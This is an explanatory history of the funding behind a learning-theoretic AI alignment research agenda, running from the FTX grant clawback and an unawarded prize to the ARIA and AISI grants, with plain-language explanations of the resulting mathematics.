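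But Demski had talked to several people who gave up on the existing posts, and he suspected that nearly everyone did. He had worked carefully through the first three and returned to his notes more than once, but he still didn't feel fluent enough to use the ideas in his own research. The successful applicant would have to understand all the mathematics, including topology, functional analysis and measure theory, and then explain it again from the beginning. The work might also include a textbook and exercises.

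One reader who replied to the advertisement had a background in mathematics and had once been excited about this kind of alignment research. He had given up on the posts too, and was no longer sure the theory was worth the time it would take to learn. He suggested that good pay might help persuade people like him. According to a later reply, MIRI did hire someone, who went on to produce some written work. The job was at MIRI, so ALTER's founding grants did not fund it.

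The FTX regrant paid for the second job, at ALTER. ALTER's *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*, which Kosoy posted on 19 April 2022, offered between $60,000 and $180,000 a year, depending on experience. ALTER based the range on US academic salaries. The researcher could live almost anywhere and didn't need a doctorate, but had to have proved nontrivial original theorems. Kosoy wanted someone who could choose a problem and solve it with little or no guidance.

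She listed ten open problems. One was to develop a theory of "antitraining", which would stop an AI system from learning about particular subjects while it learned about others. Another was to continue the work on rewards that the agent can't perceive. Several followed from her work with Appel on physicalism and infra-Bayesian logic.

A reader who asked who would be ideal for the job was told Maria-Florina Balcan or Constantinos Daskalakis, both eminent theoretical computer scientists. Another reader thought that both probably earned more than the job paid, and that they also had tenure and excellent graduate students. ALTER could offer nothing like tenure. When someone asked how long the job would last, they were told it would continue unless either side was unhappy with it or the money ran out.

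By 12 June the mathematician Vadim Weinstein had accepted the position, and ALTER expected him to start in September or October. He worked on AI safety with Kosoy. In January 2023 ALTER wrote that it was excited about his potential progress, but by then it was looking for somebody else to pay him.

### What FTX's collapse cost ALTER

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after the discovery of an $8 billion shortfall. The Future Fund's team resigned the same day and warned that the fund would probably not honour its commitments. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars from the exchange's customers.

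ALTER already had the operating grant in its bank account. Manheim told eJewishPhilanthropy that he expected to have to return it and was treating it as lost. He was not willing to spend money that might otherwise compensate the victims of the fraud. ALTER moved the money into a separate account while it tried to understand its legal position. Manheim said the nonprofit was stable but had stopped several things it was doing or planning.

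Because ALTER had taken money from FTX, its bank also barred it from receiving any from international organisations. In January 2023 ALTER still had not collected grants that other funders had awarded it. It didn't name these grants, but they probably included SFF's $400,000, the only other large grant on record from 2022. ALTER hoped to solve the problem within months and thought Effective Altruism Israel might lend it money in the meantime. Even if it received every outstanding grant, it expected its money to last only until the end of 2023, a year earlier than it had previously expected.

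In its update on the second half of 2023, ALTER reported that it had settled the dispute by agreeing to return everything it had not spent to the FTX debtors, the bankrupt companies recovering money for creditors. ALTER did not have to return roughly a third of the "initial grant", which it had already spent or committed before the bankruptcy.

If the initial grant was $320,000, ALTER kept about $107,000 and returned about $213,000. These are estimates because ALTER gave only the fraction. ALTER could be expected to have used about a third of the grant by the bankruptcy, since five months had passed since its June announcement, or 28% of the 18 months the grant was to cover. Counting only $107,000 from FTX, the four founding grants total about $582,000, and SFF's share rises from half to more than two thirds.

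Very little of the FTX money can have reached the LTA before the bankruptcy. Weinstein was due to start in September at the earliest. Even if he started on the first of the month at the top of the advertised salary range, he would have earned about $35,000 by 11 November, roughly a third of the $100,000 that Kosoy received from the LTFF in 2020. The regrant may have had other costs, and ALTER may have owed Weinstein pay for the period after 11 November.

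In January 2023 ALTER had found "strong interest" in replacing Weinstein's funding, though it did not say from whom, and was trying to complete the arrangements. Its update a year later doesn't mention Weinstein, although by then a US project under the fiscal sponsor Ashgro was managing the money for an extra researcher to work with Kosoy.

### The ALTER Prize

On 17 September 2022, eight weeks before the bankruptcy, Kosoy announced that ALTER would pay $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the LTA by 1 October 2023. The prize was mainly another way to find mathematicians to hire. ALTER would consider any winner for a job like Weinstein's but didn't guarantee one. Kosoy was willing to comment on good proposals but promised no mentoring, because the prize was partly meant to identify people who could do without it.

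Entrants could choose from eight topics, most of which had also been in the job advertisement. One was the behavior of many learning agents playing games against each other, where nonrealizability is hard to avoid. Kosoy wanted to know how far infra-Bayesianism would help there.

Another topic was traps. An agent that faces them can still look for the policy that does best on average under its prior, but finding that policy is NP-hard if the agent may choose any policy. Kosoy suggested studying how hard the problem is when the agent considers only policies that a finite-state machine could carry out. Another possibility was to start from a policy known to be safe and improve on it.

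A winning entry had to contain either a new and difficult theorem or an unexpected new definition with a range of natural properties, and entrants had a year to produce one. Kosoy's examples of earlier results that would have qualified when they were new all came from the agenda's own literature. They included the definition at the centre of infra-Bayesian physicalism and one of the basic definitions of infra-Bayesianism itself, so an outsider had to produce something comparable to the subject's founding work.

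The rules excluded anyone ALTER employed or supported, its board members, the judges, and the judges' partners and close relatives. Kosoy would choose three finalists. Kosoy's *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER* listed the judges as Kosoy herself, Appel, the podcast host Daniel Filan, and Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in theoretical computer science. Each judge would give each finalist between 0 and 4 points, and ALTER would award the prize only if the best total was at least 12 out of 16. An entry that got a zero from one judge could win only with full marks from the other three. Kosoy and Appel could give at most 8 points between them, so a winner also needed at least 4 points from the other two judges.

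ALTER confirmed in January 2023 that it was funding the prize itself, but it did not say which grant the money would come from. The FTX operating grant might have covered the prize when Kosoy announced it. ALTER stopped using that money after the bankruptcy, so the most likely source was SFF's general grant.

ALTER did not have to pay, because the judges decided that the only entry wasn't good enough.

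This was a poor result after a year of waiting, though the prize cost little because nobody won the $50,000. The 2018 contest that Kosoy won had drawn twelve entrants for a much smaller prize, but it accepted essays and covered all of alignment. Around the end of 2023, ALTER asked people interested in mathematical alignment to identify themselves, and well over a hundred did, so lack of interest in the general subject doesn't explain the difference. Presumably, far fewer of them could prove a difficult new theorem in Kosoy's framework.

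The form of the reward probably mattered too. When the communicator's job was discussed that spring, some readers had proposed a bounty instead of a salary. Another replied that he probably wouldn't take on such a long and difficult project for a chance at a prize, especially if somebody's subjective judgement decided the result. Kosoy's contest required at least as much work on similar terms, but the April advertisement, which offered a salary, had found a mathematician in less than eight weeks.

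## Small grants and two unfunded Manifund requests, 2023–2025

### Half of Kosoy's stipend

The LTA had lost its funding for a second mathematician in the FTX bankruptcy, but Kosoy's own pay came from other funders. In January 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund gave her $100,000, the same amount as in 2020. According to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), this covered half of her stipend for two years and MIRI paid the other half, so each paid about $50,000 a year.

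Oliver Habryka wrote up this grant too, and he sounded less enthusiastic than he had in 2020. He had engaged relatively little with the core of the agenda and had not found anyone who could explain it to him straightforwardly. He had heard that Filan's podcast with Kosoy was an easier introduction. He again relied on positive references and on Kosoy's contributions to other people's discussions.

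Habryka's best guess was that Kosoy's work would mainly expose confusions and mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works, which would help researchers choose between approaches to alignment. He added that he was deferring to other people and didn't particularly trust this prediction. Kosoy hopes for proofs of safety, but Habryka thought the grant was worth making without assuming she would produce them.

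In the same document, Habryka explained a one-year stipend of $220,000 for Alexander Turner, another alignment researcher. Habryka had disagreed with most of Turner's choices of research direction, but Turner's results had persuaded him he was at least partly wrong. He hadn't studied Kosoy's theorems closely, so they could not change his mind in the same way. Kosoy's combined stipend was about $100,000 a year, less than half of Turner's, and her modest pay is one reason the agenda cost so little. Habryka usually set stipends by starting from industry pay less 30%, which for someone with Kosoy's years in software would probably have come to more than she received.

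The LTFF had grown a great deal since 2020. Between January 2022 and April 2023, it paid out about $12.2 million in 327 grants, an average of roughly $37,000. Kosoy's grant was well above that average but less than 1% of the total, whereas her 2020 grant was 28% of its round. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, so it was probably still paying for part of Kosoy's work indirectly.

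### A lottery winner replaces FTX

By mid-2023, ALTER (2023) had a promise of money from a donor lottery to fund another researcher, replacing what it had lost from FTX. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations and one of them, drawn at random, decides where the whole pot goes. As EA Forum's *Donor lotteries* explains, someone who puts in $1,000 might get a 1% chance of directing $100,000. They direct the same amount on average as if they had donated the $1,000 themselves, but they need to research charities only if they win. A winner can also fund things that a small donor can't, such as a mathematician's salary.

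*Donor lotteries aren't worth the effort* objects that a donor lottery chooses its decision-maker by luck, while a grantmaking fund chooses people for their ability to judge projects. This drawback mattered less for an agenda that few professional grantmakers could assess. A single winner who understood the mathematics, or trusted someone who did, could fund it without persuading a committee. Neither the winner's name nor their reasons are public, so it is impossible to say whether that happened here. The same essay notes that winners rarely publish their reasoning, and that the last one to do so won the 2018–2019 lottery.

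Kosoy later described the lottery as managed by Effective Ventures, the charity that also housed the LTFF. Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* lists three draws on 24 January 2023, for $100,000, $500,000 and $2 million. The next draw was a year later, after ALTER had announced the promise, so the money probably came from one of those three, although an earlier winner might still have had some left.

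The amount is also uncertain. By the end of 2023, a project at the American fiscal sponsor Ashgro was managing the money for the extra researcher. Grantable's *Ashgro Inc*, which draws on US tax filings, shows that Effective Ventures' American charity paid Ashgro $150,000 in 2023 and $658,705 in 2024, both for "research and collaboration on AI alignment". Ashgro hosted several other AI safety projects, and Effective Ventures also paid out LTFF grants, so much of this money may have been unrelated to Kosoy. If the lottery money arrived this way in 2023, it was at most $150,000, or about one researcher's salary for a year.

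ALTER also reported that its first hire for the agenda had been less successful than it had hoped. The 2022 advertisement had asked for somebody who needed little or no guidance. Kosoy now planned to give new researchers more of her time, and to hire people only once she understood what they intended to work on. ALTER also considered a research manager critical, but had no money for one. Expanding the LTA now required more than money for another salary, because each new researcher would also take up some of Kosoy's time, and she produced much of the research.

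### One award in two parts

The largest award of this period was $339,900 for ALTER, which Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed in its announcement for the second half of the year. The total consists of $316,900 that ALTER received in the first of two batches of Lightspeed Grants and another $23,000. The entry shows the $316,900 in brackets after the total, so adding the two figures would count the $316,900 twice.

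The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and ALTER agree on both amounts but describe them differently:

| Amount | In SFF's announcement | In ALTER's account |
|---|---|---|
| $316,900 | First batch of Lightspeed money, for general support | Lightspeed money, for learning theory only |
| $23,000 | Second batch of Lightspeed money, for general support | SFF money, for general expenses and then learning theory |
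| $339,900 | Total | Total |

SFF's table lists Jaan Tallinn as the source of the whole $339,900, so the disagreement about the $23,000 doesn't change who paid. EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience* follows ALTER's version, crediting SFF with $423,000 (the $400,000 founding grant plus the $23,000) and listing the $316,900 from Lightspeed separately.

The two parts are connected because Lightspeed and SFF had many of the same applicants, and Tallinn was the largest donor to both. Each had its own panel. Lightspeed settled its amounts first, and SFF took them into account to avoid accidentally giving an applicant too much. For example, if SFF's panel wanted ALTER to have about $340,000 in all, it would add only about $23,000, since Lightspeed was already providing $316,900.

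This was good for the LTA but awkward for ALTER. ALTER said that Lightspeed's money was only for learning theory, while SFF's could go to general expenses first. The restricted money had counted against the unrestricted money, so 93% of the award was reserved for one programme. In mid-2024 ALTER confirmed that the combined award had not fully funded its core work for that year. SFF's label of "general support" is misleading, because ALTER could not spend the whole sum as it liked.

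The award was the fifth largest of the more than eighty Lightspeed awards that SFF listed, and the part reserved for learning theory was more than three times the size of either of the LTFF's grants to Kosoy. The largest Lightspeed award, $493,000, was for Orthogonal, another group trying to solve alignment through theory. Lightspeed's panel was evidently willing to fund unusual mathematical approaches on a scale that the LTFF was not.

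### A second employer, and then a separate organisation

ALTER could have spent all of the Lightspeed money itself, but it considered asking Lightcone, which ran Lightspeed, to send some of it to the new project at Ashgro for learning-theoretic work outside Israel. The project was independent of ALTER, although ALTER supported it and Manheim ran its operations.

A fiscal sponsor made practical sense. Ashgro administers grants and handles accounting and personnel for its projects, typically charging 5% to 10% of a project's income. ALTER's bank had blocked its foreign grants for months after the FTX bankruptcy. ALTER had mostly resolved that problem by mid-2023, but the episode showed the risk of routing all the agenda's money through one account in Israel. ALTER did not cite this risk as a reason for starting the project, whose stated purpose was to pay for work done elsewhere.

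The project hired Gergely Szucs by the end of 2023 and Alex Appel by mid-2024. ALTER linked Appel's hiring to MIRI's move away from mathematical research. According to the project's donation page, *LTER (Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, Kosoy managed the research and the project employed Szucs and Appel. Kosoy worked for ALTER, which employed her as a subcontractor after Ashgro signed a contract with the British agency ARIA.

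The similar names of the two organisations make their funding hard to trace. ALTER, the Israeli nonprofit, called the American project "ALTER-US". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Big Nonprofits Post*, listed it as the "Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources" Project, whose initials also spell ALTER. Ashgro's 2023 tax filing, as copied in Intellispect's *Ashgro Inc*, lists "ALTER" among the sponsor's programmes. That almost certainly means the American project, but a reader could easily mistake it for the Israeli nonprofit and credit one organisation with the other's income.

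During 2024, ALTER was separating the mathematical research more fully from its own work. Its experience with SFF that year suggests one reason this could help. ALTER received a small Speculation Grant but nothing in SFF's main round, which had more good applications than money. One of the people deciding told ALTER that organisations with several priorities were harder to evaluate. Another objected that Israel was not a priority country, which ALTER thought was a misunderstanding because its policy work was mostly international. Once the research had its own organisation, funders interested in Kosoy's theorems no longer had to evaluate ALTER's other projects, such as its work on salt in Israel.

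By July 2025 the research group, CORAL, was separate from ALTER, although ALTER still helped with administration. ALTER announced at the same time that Szucs was leaving to pursue interests unrelated to mathematics or AI alignment. That left Kosoy and Appel, who had started infra-Bayesianism in 2020. ALTER also had new grants from two of SFF's Speculators that summer, but they were for AI policy, so they don't count as funding for the LTA.

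### What the researchers proved

For some time the American project produced little. In mid-2024 ALTER said it had "promising directions but no additional concrete outputs", though Szucs had recently posted his work on quantum mechanics. Between May 2024 and June 2025, Kosoy announced three papers, all of which extend learning theory to hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified.

The earliest, on linear infra-Bayesian bandits, came out of Kosoy's master's thesis. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses between options without knowing how rewarding each one is. For example, a courier might have ten thousand possible routes, far too many to test. If the expected travel time depends only on a route's miles of motorway and miles of city street, the courier needs to estimate just two numbers, and can learn a lot about every route from a few dozen trips. Problems with this structure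 are called linear bandits.

In Kosoy's version, the unknown numbers determine only some of what can happen. They might fix the average speed on motorways, for example, while an adversary controls the city traffic within certain limits. Kosoy gave an algorithm whose regret grows roughly like the square root of the number of rounds, measured against what a courier who knew those limits could guarantee. The bound depends on how many numbers are unknown, so adding thousands of routes described by the same numbers doesn't make it worse.

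She also found a difficulty that ordinary linear bandits don't have. In her setting, a hypothesis is a set of equations that the probabilities of outcomes must satisfy, and none of those probabilities can be negative. Geometrically, the equations define a flat surface that cuts through the space of all probability distributions, and the hypothesis allows only the distributions on that surface. If the surface meets the space at a shallow angle, a distribution can lie very close to the surface but far from every distribution the hypothesis allows. The learner's data will then barely contradict the hypothesis, even though the payoff it implies is badly wrong. Kosoy's bound gets worse as this angle gets shallower.

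The paper on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory that Kosoy announced in April 2025 is Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. Besides improving the regret bound for one standard type of problem, it answers a more general question, which is how to tell whether a problem can be learned at a reasonable rate at all. The answer uses a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient, which other researchers had developed for ordinary learning problems. It measures how much a learner can lose per round while finding out almost nothing. In simplified form, it is

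$$\mathrm{dec}(\varepsilon)=\min_{p}\ \max_{h}\ \left\{\text{regret of } p \text{ under } h \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\!\left[D^2(\hat M(a),h(a))\right]\le \varepsilon^2\right\}$$

$p$ is the learner's random choice of action, $\hat M(a)$ is its current prediction of what happens after action $a$, and $h(a)$ is the set of distributions that a hypothesis allows. $D$ is the distance from the prediction to the nearest member of that set. The learner chooses $p$, and an opponent then picks the most damaging hypothesis that is hard to distinguish from what the learner already believes.

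Suppose one lever has an average reward of 0.5 and another has an average reward slightly higher or lower, by $\Delta$. The learner pulls each lever half the time. Each pull of the uncertain lever provides information on the order of $\Delta^2$, so the opponent can hide a difference of at most about $\varepsilon$, and the learner's loss per round is also proportional to $\varepsilon$. Over $T$ rounds, the differences that stay hidden are around $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the total loss is around $T \times 1/\sqrt{T} = \sqrt{T}$. In 10,000 rounds, a difference of about 0.01 can stay hidden, and the total loss is around 100. But if nothing the learner does reveals which lever is better, the coefficient doesn't shrink, and the losses grow in proportion to $T$.

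Appel and Kosoy proved that the same test works when hypotheses are sets. An algorithm can keep regret to $T$ raised to some power below 1 exactly when the coefficient shrinks like some power of $\varepsilon$. Their upper and lower bounds don't match, so the test can show that a problem is learnable without giving the best possible exponent. The test also doesn't account for computing time.

*Ambiguous Online Learning*, the June 2025 paper, is about prediction rather than action. The learner may name several outcomes instead of one. Its prediction is correct if the actual outcome is among them and the true hypothesis allows every outcome it named. The second condition stops the learner from succeeding by naming every outcome. For example, if the true hypothesis allows rain or cloud today, "rain or cloud" is always correct, "rain" is correct only if it rains, and "rain, cloud or snow" is wrong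 whatever happens.

The learner sees the weather but not the list of allowed outcomes. If it leaves out cloud and the day is cloudy, it discovers the mistake at once, but if it wrongly includes snow, it may never find out. When the allowed outcomes are the same every day, a cautious learner can handle this by naming only the outcomes it has already seen. It then makes at most one mistake for each allowed outcome, so at most two in this example, however many days it plays.

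Kosoy showed that for every class of hypotheses, the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee over $N$ rounds either stays constant, grows like $\sqrt{N}$, or grows like $N$, apart from logarithmic factors. Over 10,000 rounds, these rates correspond to a small fixed number of mistakes, about 100 mistakes, and a constant proportion of all the predictions. No class has a best guarantee between these rates, such as $N^{2/3}$.

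Unlike the earlier forum posts, these papers gave funders evidence from peer review. Appel presented the decision-estimation paper at COLT 2025, the main conference on learning theory, and the paper from Kosoy's thesis was due to appear in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Habryka had needed private references to judge whether the mathematics was any good, whereas a later funder could cite reviewers who had no stake in alignment. However, those reviewers were judging the mathematics, not its value for alignment.

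### A $400,000 budget

Kosoy's Manifund request to fund a third researcher contains CORAL's only public budget. She wrote that CORAL had spent roughly $400,000 in the previous year, with money from ARIA, the donor lottery, the LTFF, MIRI and SFF. The form asked how much she had raised in the last twelve months, but she gave the amount spent. Some of the money may therefore have arrived earlier, so the $400,000 can't be added to the grants described above as new income.

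The request is undated but probably comes from 2025. It describes a team of two, which fits the period after Szucs's departure, which ALTER reported in July 2025. It also lists LTFF money as part of the past year's funding. If the LTFF's two years of funding began in January 2023, they ended around January 2025, so the request must have been written by early 2026.

Kosoy didn't say how much came from each source. If the LTFF and MIRI were each still paying her a stipend of $50,000 a year, they covered at most $100,000, or a quarter of the total. ARIA, the lottery and SFF would then have provided at least $300,000. The SFF money could have been left over from the 2023 award or come from a later grant.

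With two researchers, the budget works out at about $200,000 per person, including overheads and travel, or less if Szucs was on the payroll for part of the year. At this rate, the $316,900 from Lightspeed would have lasted CORAL about nine and a half months. The grant was large by the standards of these funders, but Kosoy would soon have to look for another.

### Two requests on Manifund

Kosoy wanted the third researcher to work on one of three subjects: how learning algorithms take advantage of a world built from reusable parts, which might explain why deep learning works so well; how agents reason about their own thinking, including how they avoid traps; or how several agents can learn about each other when none can fully model the rest.

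She said the project could fail because CORAL might not find a suitable person, the person might not be skilled enough, or the line of research might not work. The first two worries were realistic, given ALTER's experience with its first hire and with a $50,000 prize that nobody won. The request closed with $0 raised and no comments.

An earlier request also went unfunded. In *Grant for Research into Infrabayesian Physicalism (GRIP)*, Paul Rapoport asked for money to work on the theory outside Kosoy's group. He hoped to win the ALTER Prize, so he probably wrote the request before the competition closed on 1 October 2023. He had a doctorate in pure mathematics but acknowledged that he had no particular track record beyond it.

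Rapoport proposed to write a clearer explanation of infra-Bayesianism, a task for which MIRI had advertised a job in 2022. He already had a first draft, which he said a few people had used to great effect. He also planned to prove a major result in infra-Bayesian physicalism or logic. With enough money, he and a collaborator would try to build a small learning agent that could solve decision puzzles such as Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues reported the first working infra-Bayesian agent in 2026. Rapoport intended to switch to another framework if infra-Bayesianism turned out to be the wrong one.

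The two failed requests are weak evidence that regrantors thought poorly of the agenda. Nobody commented on either request, so there are no published objections to assess. Rapoport was a newcomer asking to work on a subject that few regrantors could follow. Kosoy had a long record, but her request showed that five funders were already paying for her group, and readers might reasonably have thought that a smaller project needed the money more.

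The cost of a salary may also have deterred regrantors. Manifund's payments to projects at Ashgro in 2023 and 2024 ranged from $5,110 to $144,650, according to Grantable. If a third researcher cost as much as the first two, CORAL needed about $200,000, so it probably had to persuade more than one regrantor.

Those payments totaled $273,837 and went to four other AI safety projects, including the research group Timaeus. None went to Kosoy's project, even though it had the same fiscal sponsor and could have received money the same way. Ashgro's filings would not show a regrant paid directly to an individual, but there is no sign of one to Kosoy, Appel or Szucs. The public record shows two requests to Manifund for infra-Bayesian work and no regrants.

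## British government and Open Philanthropy money, 2024–2026

In 2024 the LTA received its first government grant, from the British research agency ARIA. The money came from ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, which aims to use mathematical models to check that AI systems are safe. The programme's page gives a budget of £59 million and lists 22 projects on the underlying theory, including "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", which Kosoy led at ALTER.

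### What ARIA wanted

ARIA invited proposals for TA1.1, the theory part of the programme, on 11 April 2024. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), described a plan in which people and AI systems would write a mathematical description of the part of the world relevant to a task, such as running an electricity grid, and specify which outcomes were harmful. An AI system could then control the grid if it came with a proof that the probability of harm was below an agreed limit.

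Since nobody can describe a grid exactly, ARIA wanted each description to allow a whole class of probability models, and the proof had to hold for all of them:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{M}} P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the class of models and $\varepsilon$ is the limit. Suppose a controller causes a blackout on 2% of heatwave days and 0.1% of other days, and the engineers know only that between 5% and 15% of days will have a heatwave. At the midpoint of 10%, the chance of a blackout on any given day is 0.29%. At 15%, it is 0.385%. If the limit is 0.35%, the controller passes at the midpoint but fails ARIA's test, which uses the worst case.

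An infra-Bayesian agent compares its options in the same way, by trying to maximise its worst-case expected utility. If its utility is 0 when there is a blackout and 1 when there isn't, its worst-case expected utility is 1 minus the highest probability of a blackout. ARIA's limit on harm therefore sets a minimum for the agent's worst-case expected utility.

ARIA described credal sets as "an elegant baseline combination" of ordinary probability and uncertainty without assigned probabilities. It listed imprecise probability based on convex sets among the themes it welcomed. It also gave more weight to how concisely a framework could describe a system than to how much computation the framework needed, which suited the infra-Bayesian agenda because its algorithms are often too slow to run.

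Kosoy's work only partly fit what ARIA wanted. The theory projects were supposed to lead to a language for writing, combining and revising models, and ARIA wanted a dissertation-length definition of it. ARIA hoped the language could handle everything from differential equations to a neural network with 100 million parameters. Kosoy's theorems are mostly about how an agent learns which set of distributions is correct, rather than the notation for describing that set. But ARIA did not expect any one project to cover all of this. Applicants only had to show that their problem might well need solving along the way.

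Some of Kosoy's later work was closer to what ARIA wanted, which included models that people could assemble from smaller ones. In July 2025 ALTER reported that she and Appel were developing new ideas in compositional learning theory, which is about learning in a world made of reusable parts.

ARIA attached more conditions than Kosoy's earlier funders had. The LTFF had paid her to pursue her own agenda. ARIA asked applicants for success criteria precise enough, in principle, to enter into a proof-checking program, such as proving three particular properties of a new construction. It also asked them to explain how the project differed from what they would have done anyway. A team that wanted to switch to a different problem had to discuss it with ARIA's programme director.

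The programme director also led the selection, with advice from technical reviewers inside and outside ARIA. Foreign applicants, including the Israeli organisation ALTER, had to show that their work would benefit the UK, and ARIA compared them with the next best British proposal. ARIA's choice of ALTER is good evidence that it wanted this kind of mathematics, although it also funded more projects than the 10 to 16 it had expected.

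### A grant of £345,117

Kosoy's ARIA grant was almost certainly £345,117, or about $460,000 at the time. ARIA's programme page doesn't give the amount, but its *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) lists a 12-month grant of that size under Safeguarded AI, signed on 23 September 2024 with Ashgro, the fiscal sponsor of Kosoy's American project.

The entry doesn't name Kosoy, ALTER or the research, so the link is an inference. It is a strong one because the American project's donation page mentions a contract between Ashgro and ARIA. Every other Safeguarded AI grant that ARIA signed that quarter also appears to match a university, organisation or independent researcher on its list of theory projects. Ashgro doesn't match anyone on the list, and ALTER is on it but has no entry of its own.

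The grant was the fourth largest Safeguarded AI grant of the quarter and about one and a half times the median. It was also larger than any earlier grant known to be specifically for the LTA, including Lightspeed's $316,900. CORAL later put its annual spending at about $400,000, so the grant could have paid for most or all of a year's work.

Some of it went on administration. Ashgro's usual fee of 5% to 10% would come to between £17,000 and £35,000. ALTER also reported unrestricted income from overheads, contracts and reimbursements, including for its work with ARIA and the think tank RAND. It used this income for lobbying and for projects that its other grants didn't cover, so a little of the ARIA money may have supported ALTER's policy work.

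ARIA paid Ashgro £28,458 on 12 December 2024, according to the following quarter's edition of ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2024). This is close to a twelfth of the grant, or one month's share. ARIA lists only payments above £25,000, so it may have made smaller ones too.

### Why ARIA lists the project as closed

ARIA now marks Kosoy's project and six of the other theory projects as closed, and the remaining 15 as active. It doesn't explain the label, but "closed" probably means that the grant reached its end. ARIA had committed money to the theory projects only until September 2025, which is also twelve months after the Ashgro grant was signed.

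A second phase was due to run until September 2026, but researchers had to submit new proposals to join it. ARIA has not published who applied, so Kosoy may have been turned down or may not have applied. ARIA had budgeted £1.9 million for this phase, compared with up to £3.5 million for the first, and planned to concentrate on a single language under one lead author, so some good projects would have had to stop.

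ARIA planned to make its decisions in March 2025, about six months after the Ashgro grant began. Kosoy announced the paper on decision-estimation theory in April and the one on ambiguous online learning in June, so if ARIA kept to its timetable, it had little finished work from the grant to judge.

ARIA also planned to assess how useful each project was to the others. Twice a year, researchers would fill in a confidential survey about whose results they used and who was good to collaborate with. ARIA wanted these answers to approximate each project's Shapley value, a game-theory measure of what one member contributes to a group. To calculate it, you imagine the members joining one at a time and average what each adds on joining over every possible order. If two projects are worthless separately but worth £10 million together, each adds nothing when it joins first and £10 million when it joins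 second, so each has a Shapley value of £5 million.

This could have disadvantaged the LTA. Many of the other teams worked in category theory, the mathematics of how structures relate and combine, and might have had little use for even a good new regret bound. But the survey results are not public, and ARIA also closed projects clearly based on category theory, including one at University College London and another at the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification.

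ARIA remained interested in the kind of uncertainty that infra-Bayesianism addresses. In May 2026 the new programme director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that the theory should accommodate both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability. However, she bet mainly on category theory and diagrams for the common language.

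By then ARIA had changed its plans for the whole programme because AI had advanced faster than it expected and an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only with mathematically verified safeguards had become less likely. ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to develop machine learning systems and moved the money to the part of the programme that includes the theory. A general shortage of money therefore doesn't explain why some theory projects are closed, although much of the extra money may have gone into software.

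### The Alignment Project

In mid-2026 ALTER wrote that "AISI / ARIA" and Open Philanthropy money would support Kosoy's work with CORAL, including her salary and research team, until about the end of 2027. AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

ALTER did not name the British grant or give its amount. It probably came from the Alignment Project, an international fund that AISI leads and ARIA helps finance. It could also have been a further grant from Safeguarded AI, which is also due to finish at the end of 2027. But that would not explain why ALTER mentioned AISI, and ARIA lists Kosoy's project there as closed.

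The Alignment Project launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. New backers later brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The first round attracted over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The average grant works out at about £450,000, and individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

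AISI first judged each application on its relevance, feasibility, originality and practical usefulness, and on the team's ability. Its staff then helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets and explain more clearly how the research would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the final versions. The staff's help could matter a great deal to an LTA applicant, since Kosoy has often had to explain the purpose of her mathematics in private.

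AISI also knew Kosoy's work before it chose the projects. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda AISI published for applicants, cites her writing from 2022 and 2023 in one of its open questions. AISI wanted guarantees for agents that, unlike AIXI, could run on real hardware. It asked for a way to write hypotheses that favours simple ones and lets an agent both find the best plan and calculate its expected regret in a reasonable time. It suggested two of Kosoy's constructions as starting points.

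AISI used "a reasonable time" to mean one that grows only moderately with the length of the hypothesis. A factory with 20 machines, each either on or off, can be described in 20 lines, one per machine, but it has $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible states. With 40 machines, the description is only twice as long, but there are about a trillion states, so an algorithm that checks every state soon becomes too slow to use. If the running time instead grew as the cube of the description's length, doubling the number of machines would multiply it by only eight.

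Another of AISI's questions is close to Kosoy's interests, although it doesn't cite her. An agent can run programs or consult other AI models while it works, but must learn what these tools do. AISI asked for a proof that such an agent could learn this from few queries and perform well. Kosoy had suggested three subjects for a new researcher on Manifund, one of which was how agents reason about their own thinking.

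The LTFF had relied mainly on references, whereas AISI could point to particular constructions and ask for specific improvements. This is good evidence that a reviewer at AISI could have understood an application from CORAL, but citing a researcher does not show that AISI decided to fund her.

### Open Philanthropy's two kinds of support

Open Philanthropy has supported both ALTER and CORAL. ALTER announced a grant from Open Philanthropy in July 2025 without giving the amount. The grant was only for AI policy, so ALTER could not spend it on Kosoy's research.

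The support for CORAL is Open Philanthropy's first known direct funding of the LTA. Its money had previously reached Kosoy only through MIRI and probably the LTFF. ALTER's mid-2026 update doesn't give the amount, the date or Open Philanthropy's reasons. Open Philanthropy may have studied the mathematics closely, or it may equally have relied on a trusted adviser or on ARIA's earlier decision to fund the work.

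CORAL probably started spending money from Open Philanthropy and AISI no earlier than the second half of 2025. Kosoy named neither as a funder in her Manifund request, which probably dates from between July 2025 and early 2026.

In the same update, ALTER credited its own support to "cG" (Coefficient Giving) but CORAL's to Open Philanthropy, the same foundation's name until November 2025. This weakly suggests that CORAL's grant came before the name change, though people often keep using an old name.

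In July 2025, ALTER announced that Kosoy's team was now a separate organisation and had received "new and additional support", but didn't say from whom. The support can't have been an Alignment Project grant, because that fund had only just launched. It could have been an early commitment from Open Philanthropy or money from one of SFF's Speculators.

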